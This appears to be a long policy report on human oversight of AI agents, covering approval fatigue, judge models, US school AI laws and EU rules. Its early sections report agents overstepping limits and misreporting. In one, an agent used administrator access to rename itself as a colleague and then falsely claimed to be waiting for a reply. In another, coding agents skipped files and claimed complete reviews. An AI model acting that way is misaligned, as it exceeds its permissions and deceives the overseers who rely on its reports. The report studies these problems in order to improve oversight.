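Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much correction matters. In the model, a run has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. Once it has gone wrong, it has a 5% chance of failing for good at each further step. Only about one run in ten is still going after 100 steps if errors are never corrected, compared with about six in ten if each step has a 25% chance of correcting the error. Although the numbers are invented, catching mistakes during the run seems to do far more good than requiring approval at the end.

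The paper's running example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A school agent that texted the wrong parent about an absence might likewise record that the family had not responded.

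Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked together. The original error typically came early, about 18% of the way through. In 68 of the runs, something in the record, such as a web page with a different figure, contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 19 others, an agent noted the contradiction and carried on. None of the attempts at recovery fully removed the error. Agents often changed their next action but kept the false assumption.

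Someone who sees only the final answer before approving it has no way to tell whether an agent produced it. In 25 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

One limit of the study is that an AI model, Claude, did the annotation and no people repeated it. Claude's choice of where each run went wrong fell within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the cases that could be compared. Claude also judged that human review could have reached the error in 33% of the failures, compared with 74% for an independent judge that read the neglected evidence. Another limit is that nobody reran the tasks to see whether either kind of review would have worked.

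### The case that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent damages the abilities that supervision requires. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and give three main reasons.

The first problem is approval fatigue. An agent's user wants to finish a job, but she also has to judge whether each proposed action is correct and safe. After many requests, nearly all of them harmless, she stops paying close attention to what she approves.

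The amount of material agents produce also makes them harder to oversee. To understand why an agent did something, an overseer may need its plan, its reasoning, the tools it used and the messages it exchanged with other agents, and these records accumulate faster than anyone can read them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

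Finally, people who rely on agents lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, and add that beginners who delegate a task may never learn it well enough to supervise it. A new clerk who has only ever approved the agent's absence list may not know that one family always forgets to call, or that another family's silence is a reason to worry.

Training could also make this harm worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train agents on it, tired overseers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agents would then get better at writing such summaries, which would make careless approval even easier.

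The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on automation supports the general pattern, but much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite on lasting skill loss comes from other uses of AI or from people's own accounts. They infer the risk of a training loop and describe it as potential. Approval fatigue is easier to test because software records what people approve.

### What users approve and when they interrupt

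In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its agents. According to The Decoder, a news site, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

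Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In other words, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a blog's copy of the study's text, includes the caveat that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time. Some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

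The rise in interruptions counts against the simplest version of Mitchell and colleagues' argument, in which people gradually stop supervising. But without gates, more mistakes reach the point where someone has to interrupt. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so experienced users could be interrupting more often and still missing a larger share of mistakes.

Users now approve almost every permission request. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, and 97% in the company's August figures. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks turned off. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and should be approved.

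To check whether people were paying attention, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

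| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the human testers, the testers would have stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. A gradual loss of skill cannot explain the drop, because it happened within a single session.

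Anthropic sells the product that did well, and the testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own at risk. A school clerk who knows the families might read more carefully than they did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constant human approval but stresses that it allowed 11% of dangerous commands.

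Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contains a mistake, but the gap suggests that they give more thought to one approval request at the planning stage than to 50 later ones. For the absence agent, staff could approve the morning's list of families and the reason for contacting each one, instead of every database query.

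Even then, the agent may determine the decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis study data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and the agent argued for one chosen by coin flip. The specialists took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked later to explain their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

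Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent was not a mistake. A head teacher makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether a week abroad for a funeral counts as an authorised absence. But if the agent's drafts lean the same way in every case, the school may end up with a policy that nobody there chose.

### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share responsibility for keeping overseers alert. Some of their remedies slow overseers down at important decisions, for example by asking them to record their own view before seeing the agent's, as in Jisc's dual marking, or to say what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies save overseers' attention for decisions that need it, by letting the agent do low-risk work within fixed limits, grouping related actions into one review, and having software check whatever doesn't require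 judgement.

Employers can test whether oversight is working. If approvals get faster while the work gets more complex, the overseer may have stopped reading. Employers can test this more directly by planting known errors in the agent's output, then giving a break, a different task or more training to anyone who misses them. In the absence example, the school could add to each week's list one invented student whose record plainly shows a hospital stay. The paper warns that this is a form of surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to rate staff.

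Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI to preserve their skill. The clerk, for example, might handle every Friday's absences herself. They also recommend shifts and enforced breaks, and that nobody be responsible for checking output they benefit from.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engine users evaluate pages, while agent users have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation is impossible. The experienced Claude Code users had clearly adapted in some way, though whether they supervise well is still unknown.

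According to the paper, better explanations and logs help but do not solve the problem, although others think they will. A tired overseer may not read them, and a fluent explanation can make her trust a wrong action more. Improving the interface also does not give her rest or change a target that rewards speed.

The third objection is that developers will eventually make AI systems behave so reliably that they need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, that laws require oversight now, and that people's needs conflict, so no agent can suit everyone. Training on human ratings is not enough to solve the problem either, because people tend to prefer agreeable and confident output even when it makes them less careful.

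Anthropic's experiment raises a harder objection, which applies even if agents make mistakes. If a second model catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, an institution may be safer if the model handles routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues list automated checks among their remedies, but as a supplement to human review. For repetitive technical requests, the results suggest making the automated check the main one, provided it is good at catching the mistakes that matter to the institution.

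### When a model judges the work

A judge model receives the task, the agent's output and usually a list of criteria. It returns a score or a verdict, often with reasons. It may assess a single answer or choose the better of two. If the output gets a poor rating, the agent tries again. For the absence task, the criteria might be that each text names the right student, goes to an approved number and reveals no private information.

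A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 texts, 50 of which are wrong, and the judge rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 19 good ones. It has judged 951 correctly, or 95.1%, but a judge that accepted everything would score 95%. The useful figure is the share of wrong texts the judge accepts, here 30 out of 50, and Wang and colleagues recommend measuring that directly.

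How well AI judges agree with people depends on what the judges have to find. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 test on 55 software tasks, in which a judge that could inspect the agent's intermediate work was as reliable as the human evaluation it was compared with. Locating a mistake in a long run is much harder. In a 2026 collection of 2,518 human-annotated runs, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in less than a third of the runs.

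AI judges also have biases. Some change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. A judge might prefer its own style of writing. A school could test for this by having it grade unlabelled drafts, some written by the same model and some by another, then comparing its grades with a teacher's. A model that reviews its own reasoning with no new information may fail to improve it or may make it worse, though asking it separate questions or giving it outside feedback can help.

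The most serious weakness is that the agent and the judge rely on the same evidence. If a teacher saved the register late, both will read that the student is absent, and the judge will approve a text that alarms her parents for no reason. A second judge with the same register would not catch this error. Of the 30 wrong texts that got past the first judge, a second judge with separate evidence, such as the next lesson's register, might catch 12 or more, while one with the same evidence might catch two or three. Even judges from different companies can make the same mistake if they rely on the same file.

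Agents also tend to miss errors like the late register. In tests that Wang and colleagues cite, agents reported an obvious tool failure in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An overseer can't rely on an agent's own account of its checking either. When researchers asked coding agents to review a set of files, the agents skipped some in 68% of runs, and in four-fifths of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

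### How much human review an agent needs

An agent that checks its own work can still send doubtful cases to a person, as Texas does with essays. How much work this saves depends on whether the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital patients. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent searched the patient's records and gave a verdict with a confidence rating. A rule then determined which verdicts a clinician needed to review.

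Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own but needed different amounts of review to reach a target of 76% reliability.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases needing human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

For every 1,000 cases, the first system would require 392 reviews and the second 296. At 15 minutes per review, the second would save a clinician 24 hours, although it was slightly less accurate. A school that compared only their accuracy would see little reason to prefer one over the other.

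Both shares are surprisingly large for a gain of three or four percentage points. If reviewers never made mistakes, checking a random 12% or 13% of cases would raise either system's average to 76%. The shares are larger partly because Chatrath and colleagues choose the review rule on one set of cases and then require statistical evidence from another set that it meets the target, which calls for a margin of safety. Allowing for reviewers' own errors would raise the figures further. Wang and colleagues cite the comparison as a way to quantify the burden of oversight, but it applies only to these systems, this task and this way of choosing cases. An absence agent would need its own test on a few hundred past absences whose explanations the school knows.

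### From approving to watching

Companies that sell agents expect customers to stop approving each step. Anthropic argues in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. The company made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Eedi has similar plans for its maths tutor, in which a moderator would respond to alerts.

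Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and government. The paper rejects the idea that more autonomy is a sign of progress and proposes that an agent's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and trace what it does. The researchers have not yet tested this hypothesis, but it would explain why the same arrangement could suit a software company and be reckless in a school office with no record of what the agent did.

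The argument that human approval creates a bottleneck is strongest for actions that are frequent and easy to reverse. It is weak for the absence agent's last step, referring a family to the authorities. If the school makes two referrals a week and the head spends half an hour reviewing each, this takes an hour of her week. She should spend that time on the original registers and the parents' messages, because the agent's summary will repeat any mistake the agent made at the start.

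## What school authorities have asked for: from the 2023 US recommendation to district rules

The US government has advised schools on human oversight of AI but has set no binding rule. A head teacher who reviews every referral an absence agent proposes may be following a district or state rule, or she may have had to decide for herself. The government's fullest advice is the U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (May 2023), which made "humans in the loop" the first of its seven recommendations. More than 700 people had attended the Department's listening sessions, where they talked mostly about how to keep humans at the centre.

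### What the Department meant by a loop

The Department compared good classroom AI to an electric bike, whose rider is "fully aware and fully in control" but has less work to do. It contrasted this with a robot vacuum, which cleans without anyone's involvement.

In the 2023 US recommendation, "loop" referred to several cycles in a teacher's work, including three illustrated with chatbots. Teachers would monitor students' conversations with a chatbot and help when something went wrong. They would also check AI-written lesson plans for flaws, and help design and evaluate a homework chatbot before students used it.

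Only some of this puts a teacher in the loop in the strict sense. She is in the loop when she checks a lesson plan before it is used, but on the loop when she monitors a chatbot while it talks to students. The Department also listed ways for teachers and software to share control, which it took from the education professor Inge Molenaar. Software might only advise the teacher, or it might handle a specific task, such as sending reminders before an assignment is due. It might also take on broader work, with clear rules for when it alerts her and when she takes back control.

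The Department wanted schools to be most careful with decisions that have large consequences for a student, such as placement in the next course or a disciplinary referral. It wanted teachers to be able to see why a system recommended something and to overrule it without getting into trouble. It noted that some adaptive products chose a student's next task based on her last three maths problems and ignored whether she had a special education plan, which her teacher would know about.

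The 2023 US report also acknowledged that being in the loop could mean more work for teachers, and that people trust machines too readily. It cited research on a simulated fire in which people followed a robot's instructions even after being told the robot was broken.

### The objection that some work needs no one watching

In *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop*, the technology policy analyst Gillian Diebold calls the recommendation misguided because it makes human involvement the default for every use of AI in education. People choose where a robot vacuum goes and how it cleans, but joining in the cleaning would be counterproductive. Similarly, if a person had to take part in everything an after-school AI tutor did, a child with no adult at home to help might get no help at all.

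Diebold also argues that human involvement can preserve unfairness. Boston's human-made bus schedules had given poorer and minority students more than their share of early starts. In 2018 the district used an MIT algorithm to propose a schedule that spread the better start times evenly across the major racial groups. The district dropped the plan after strong public opposition.

The Department never asked for a person to approve everything. An after-school tutor that works alone and alerts a teacher when a conversation goes wrong would fit the last of Molenaar's options. The Boston case is also a poor argument against human approval. A district adopts a bus schedule perhaps once a year, so approving it takes little time, and the schedule affects thousands of families. The old schedule was unfair because of how people drafted it, and Boston could have let the algorithm draft the new one while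 people decided whether to adopt it. People might still reject a fairer plan, as they did, but the alternative is to impose it on them.

Diebold is right about the wording, though. A teacher who sees an alert the next morning is not "fully aware and fully in control", and a superintendent who read only the first recommendation could reasonably conclude that every output needed approval.

Civil rights advocates had the opposite complaint. NOTICE Coalition (2024) told the Department that the report "fell woefully short" because it did not meaningfully address how data-driven technologies violate the rights of young people from marginalised groups. The Department's three chatbot examples all involve teachers and lessons, so they offer little guidance to a counsellor reading a dropout score or a safety officer looking at a school camera image.

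### Sorting decisions by the harm they could do

Three years earlier, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had proposed a way to decide how much oversight each use needs. *Emerging technologies and the teaching profession*, by Vuorikari, Punie and Cabrera Giraldez, considers which parts of a teacher's work machines might take over. AI4T's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), part of a European course for teachers, explains that the report's grid sorts decisions by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

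The grid has three arrangements: teacher in the loop, teacher over the loop (the same as "on the loop"), and teacher out of the loop. Here is how three school decisions might fit them.

| Decision | Likelihood of harm | Severity | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a student has a learning disability | Moderate | High | In the loop: the software recommends and explains, and a qualified educator decides |
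| Which maths exercise a student does next | Moderate | Low | Over the loop: the teacher keeps an overview and can step in |
| Which words a vocabulary game shows a student at home | Low | Low | Out of the loop: no teacher needs to check |

The grid answers much of Diebold's objection because it requires approval only for decisions that could do serious harm. But a series of minor decisions can also do serious harm. A student who gets easy exercises for six months can end up too far behind for the next course, even though no single exercise did any damage. The Department's 2023 report raised this problem when it suggested that teachers check which students a system keeps assigning remedial work. A school using the grid would need to rate the whole series of exercises as well as each one.

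A European Digital Education Hub report, quoted by ENETOSH, argues that risk depends less on the tool than on the context in which it is used. A chart of students' quiz results may help a teacher plan a lesson, but it is far riskier for the school to use the same chart to decide who may take advanced maths.

The grid covers the harm from a wrong decision but not from a late one. For something as urgent as a gun alert, a school also has to set a time limit for the review and say what happens if nobody responds.

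### The federal government steps back

Early in his second term, President Trump issued an executive order promoting AI literacy and the use of AI in classrooms, and the Department of Education made AI a priority for its grants, according to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026). The office that produced the 2023 report no longer exists. Civil rights and student privacy laws can still apply when a school uses AI, but as of December 2026 there were no federal rules specifically for AI in schools, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*.

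That leaves the matter to the states. In 2026, FutureEd was tracking 71 bills on classroom AI in 27 states, and 11 had become law by 10 June. The bills differ widely in what they require a person to do.

| State measure | Status | AI as the basis of a decision | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma SB 1734 | Law, May 2026 | Not the "primary basis" of grading, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions | Required before use |
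| Washington SB 5956 | Died in March 2026 | Not the "sole or determinative basis" of discipline | Investigation required before discipline based only on surveillance data |
| West Virginia HB 5205 | Bill | May not make high-stakes decisions "independently" | Left to state and district policies |
| Maryland SB 720 | Law, May 2026 | No general ban | State guidance, with matching district policies and an AI coordinator in each district |

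Oklahoma's SB 1734 is the strictest of the four. The governor approved it on 12 May, according to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734* (2026). *OK SB 1734* (Oklahoma Legislature, 2026) requires an educator or other authorised employee to review AI outputs "prior to use in instruction, feedback, assessment, or decision-making". The requirement covers both the tools teachers use and those students use directly.

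A literal reading of the law would rule out an AI tutor such as Khanmigo, which answers students without prior approval. Eedi's first trial would comply, but a class of 30 students all chatting at once would need about nine tutors working at the pace reached in the company's simulation.

Lawmakers may not have intended this. BillTrack50 summarises the law's definition of "human-in-the-loop" as an educator maintaining oversight of AI outputs, which a teacher could do by reading conversations afterwards. The state education department must write guidance on AI, and districts must adopt their own policies before the 2027–28 school year. The guidance could settle whether a teacher has to approve each reply from an AI tutor. Until then, a cautious district might drop a useful tutor, while another might treat a teacher's occasional glance at a dashboard as review.

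### Sole, primary or determinative

The adjective makes a practical difference. Suppose software reports that a student copied an essay, and a deputy head suspends her after reading only that report. If the law forbids AI as the *sole* basis, the school can argue that the deputy head's judgement contributed to the decision. Michigan's law on benefit fraud has the same weakness. A ban on AI as the *determinative* basis is harder to get around, because the suspension depended on the software's report no matter who signed it. Oklahoma's "primary" is stricter still, because the deputy head would break the law by giving the report the most weight, even if she had considered other evidence.

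But a school can appear to comply with any of these wordings, since nobody can measure how much weight a person gave to a report. Washington State's bill, as drafted, dealt with this by adding a duty to investigate. A school could not suspend or expel a student, or refer her to the police, solely on the basis of surveillance data "without independent human investigation and consideration of context".

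An amendment prepared for the Washington State House defined such an investigation as a good-faith review in which an authorised employee or contractor examines the data, assesses their accuracy and reliability, and documents the reasons for the decision. Someone could check whether a school had done this, and neither a signature alone nor 50 identical explanations would count. The definition did not require the investigator to gather new evidence, such as the student's own account, though the bill left existing due process rules in force.

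The bill passed the Washington Senate by 35 votes to 13, according to the legislature's *Senate Bill Report*, but died on 12 March 2026. A district could still copy the definition into its own rules.

Other laws protect teachers' jobs but don't specify what teachers must check. Idaho's SB 1227 ensures that no AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher", as States Newsroom's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) reports. California's AB 2148, signed on 30 June, requires staff in public schools to be natural persons, a rule that a teacher who accepts every mark the software suggests would still satisfy. The original bill would also have restricted the use of AI-generated information in employment decisions, according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students*.

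### How districts use AI to hire

Districts already use AI to help make hiring decisions. In a national survey of 270 district recruiters in autumn 2025, 53% said they used AI tools. In a related survey of more than 700 people looking for teaching jobs, only 2% said they had applied to a district that used AI in hiring. Applicants who don't know about the software can't ask anyone to check its output, so a district can't rely on complaints to find errors.

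Golf, a district of 600 students near Chicago, has no human resources department. *AI Is Changing Teacher Hiring. Here's How* (Sparks, 2026) describes how David Norman, a principal there, built an AI agent on Google's Gemini model to screen applications. He removes identifying details from each application before uploading it. The agent analyses each candidate's strengths, weaknesses and fit for the job, and administrators decide whom to interview.

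Norman says the agent has made him more objective, since he used to favour people who had gone to his own university. He may be right, but even with names removed, an algorithm may infer candidates' age, sex or race from their colleges, the dates of their certificates or gaps in their careers. Having a person make the final decision may not protect them either. Sparks reports a University of Washington study in which people followed a biased hiring tool's suggestions 90% of the time, even when they thought the suggestions were poor or irrelevant.

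Indianapolis gives its software more influence. Staff used to score every application for school principal against a rubric. An AI tool now does the scoring, and a hiring committee interviews candidates with suitable scores (Merod, 2026, *District HR leaders*). The district's head of human resources, Christina Aden Hamer, says AI is "not a replacement for any decision".

This is true of the decision to hire. But if nobody reads the low-scoring applications, the tool is deciding who gets rejected at the first stage, and people are out of the loop for those candidates. Suppose 120 people apply and the tool passes 30 to the committee. Staff could score 15 of the other 90 at random, without seeing the tool's scores. At ten minutes each, this would take two and a half hours. If the tool had wrongly rejected one in five of the 90, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of those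 applicants.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers, including school districts, to have AI hiring tools independently audited for bias each year, publish the results and notify applicants. Sparks reports that the city has had trouble enforcing this, mainly because it can be hard to tell whether a product uses AI or how it reaches its results.

### What district policies leave out

Estimates of how many districts have AI rules vary widely. A study by the research organisation RAND, which Sparks cites, found that about one in ten has set a policy and that virtually none of those policies cover hiring. EdSurge's *AI Is in Schools. Teachers Are Not Ready* (2026) reports that three-quarters now have AI guidelines, based on a survey by CoSN, an association of school technology leaders. The two figures come from different questions asked at different times, and a guideline can be a page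 of advice that no school board has voted on.

Many of the policies mainly cover students' work. EdSurge's *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* found that 44.3% of the districts and schools in its dataset let students use AI only when their teacher explicitly allows it. This rule lets teachers decide whether students use a tool, but it does not cover how teachers should check a mark or recommendation the tool produces.

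Rules for decisions by staff are more scattered. Baltimore County requires safety staff to validate a gun alert before notifying the police, but the protocol covers only one product. Teachers' contracts in St. Paul, Minnesota, and Ithaca, New York, limit the use of AI to replace or evaluate teachers but don't cover its use in hiring. An Illinois bill would let families opt out of AI grading decisions, according to MultiState, a government relations firm.

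These rules don't fit agents well. Oklahoma's review requirement covers classroom and student-facing tools, so it would probably not cover an office agent that texts parents about absences, or one like Golf's that screens job applications. The requirement is also written for outputs that someone can read before using them. An agent that updates a student's file and then acts on what it wrote may leave no obvious point for review. Under the same law, school employees remain responsible for decisions informed by AI, so a clerk could be responsible for an agent's actions without having a duty or a chance to review them first.

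A district could close this gap by listing the actions an agent may take without approval, instead of the products staff may use.

### Whether the overseers have been trained

These rules rely on teachers knowing how to check an AI system's work. The share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later, according to RAND figures in Education Week (2025). If districts kept to their plans, the share would have reached nearly three-quarters by autumn 2025.

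Teachers report less training than districts do. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school, and few had learned about its risks. EdSurge reports that 82% of teachers say they have never had formal guidance on using AI in their work. A district counts as having trained teachers even if only some of them attended, which may explain part of the difference.

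Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, an association for educators, told Education Week (2026) that administrators hesitate to give guidance because AI was not part of their own training and they have little time to figure it out. In California, individual use of AI often outpaces district policy and support, according to interviews by PACE (2026), an education research centre.

Education Week (2026) describes a need for training to move beyond AI's "efficiencies". A workshop on writing lesson plans faster gives teachers no practice in noticing that a plausible mark is wrong. They could practise this by checking essays with planted marking errors.

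Maryland's new law provides for paid statewide training, in which some staff learn first and then teach their colleagues. That at least gives teachers time to attend, but they will also need time during the school year to do the checking.

### Writing oversight into the purchase

A teacher cannot inspect an AI system unless its maker built it for inspection, so some reformers want to start with the vendor contract. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Schools Spend Billions on AI* that many officials feel overwhelmed by the number of AI products on offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that many districts also lack the capacity to test vendors' claims or negotiate protective terms.

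The memo proposes that states use their existing powers to set purchasing rules for all their districts. States would require an impact assessment for any high-risk system, strictly limit predictive policing tools in schools, and encourage districts to monitor products after buying them. They would also give districts technical help and train superintendents. ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a draft law that states can adapt, defines an impact assessment as documentation of a system's accuracy, bias testing and human-oversight measures. The draft law applies only to tools that interact directly with students during teaching, so it would not cover gun detectors or hiring software.

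Purchasing rules could secure much of what the Department of Education asked for in 2023. A contract might require the vendor to show the evidence behind each recommendation, record when staff overrule one, and warn the district before replacing the model. A state can also bargain harder than a district of 600 students. But the school still has to give someone the time and authority to overrule the model, which a vendor can't do.

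The American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, has written its own contract terms that districts can add to existing agreements. Microsoft accepted them in September 2026, and Anthropic followed. The terms forbid a company to train AI models on student or teacher data and ban companion chatbots designed to make users emotionally attached. The company must report a data breach within 72 hours, and a district can end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms.

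On 2 December Microsoft added a guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools and what controls educators have. By then, about two dozen districts had expressed interest in the contract terms, according to Justin Spelhaug, who oversees the company's work with schools. He acknowledges that AI can hinder students' progress if schools use it casually and without teachers' oversight.

The terms Keierleber describes are valuable because a district can enforce them in court, unlike the Department's recommendation. But they mainly concern privacy and product safety. A school could follow all of them and still let software decide which students need remedial reading, without a teacher checking its decisions.

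### Parents who want AI out of the classroom

Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, became alarmed when her fourth-grade son told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. She and other parents campaigned for a moratorium on AI in New York City classrooms. She says that without meaningful guardrails, it feels like "the Wild West". She calls the Microsoft terms "a giant nothingburger" because they do not adequately address AI's effects on students' learning and well-being.

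Her objection points to losses that a school can miss if it checks only whether AI's answers are correct. A teacher may correctly approve 30 reading assessments and never notice that the students have stopped reading whole books. Robert Carroll, a New York assemblyman, makes a related argument for his bill to keep most AI out of classrooms below ninth grade, with exceptions for diagnostic tests and students with disabilities. He thinks children should learn basic skills before they use tools that can do the work for them. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, 70% of teachers worried that AI was keeping students from learning important skills, and half of students said that using it in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure actual losses.

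The parents have had some success. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that students use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles soon announced broad restrictions for students of all ages.

Superintendents' representatives doubt that bans work, because a student can open a chatbot on her own phone, with no teacher watching. Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, thinks nobody has much evidence yet for any of these policies, including moratoriums. New York could use its year to collect some by testing a few tools in a small number of schools and comparing what students can do without them.

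The moratorium covers only tools that students use. Schools can still use software that screens job applicants, flags absences or looks for guns, although its mistakes may do more harm than a bad maths hint.

Districts may also find it hard to turn AI off. Google has said that districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine, and 39 Democrats in Washington have asked federal regulators to investigate. Officials in Los Angeles have disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. A district that depends on one company for search, email and documents may have the legal right to refuse an AI feature but be unable to do without the services bundled with it.

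## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Schools in the European Union are subject to two laws that apply in every member state, whereas in the United States a school's duty to involve a person in AI decisions depends on its state and district. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively, but schools will not have to meet that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

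### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a university application would have such an effect, while choosing a student's next maths exercise normally would not.

The article has three exceptions. An organisation may let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. The regulation's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children.

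Under 2018 guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an institution cannot avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having someone sign at the end. A token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Another way to avoid the duty would be to have one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would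 have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

Suppose a company sells schools a score that estimates each 12-year-old's risk of failing on the academic track. One school sends every child who scores above 60 to the vocational track, and the head signs each placement without further review. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the company's score could itself count as the decision, so the company would need one of the three exceptions. The school's placement would also be open to challenge, because the head's signature is a token gesture.

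If the head instead read the teachers' reports, met the parents and decided against the score in 30 cases out of 100, the score would be only one piece of evidence. The Court did not say how often a person must disagree with the score. A school that always follows the score could still argue that it examined each case and found the score right, but it would need records to show this.

Under Baum and Laux's causal test, the head is in the loop even when she signs without looking, but they accept that the test cannot determine whether a score legally counts as a decision.

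### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act starts from the design of the system. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do:

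1. **Understand the system's capacities and limits** well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. A teacher might need to know that an essay marker is unreliable on poetry.
2. **Stay aware of automation bias**, especially when the system gives information or recommendations to someone who will make a decision.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** If the software reports 80% confidence in a mark, the teacher should know whether this means an 80% chance that the mark is exactly right or within two points.
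4. **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system in a particular case.
5. **Intervene in the system or stop it**, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not give a weekly spelling test the same controls as a university entrance exam. They cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. They do not cover the overseer's motives, such as a deputy head's reluctance to lower the school's results.

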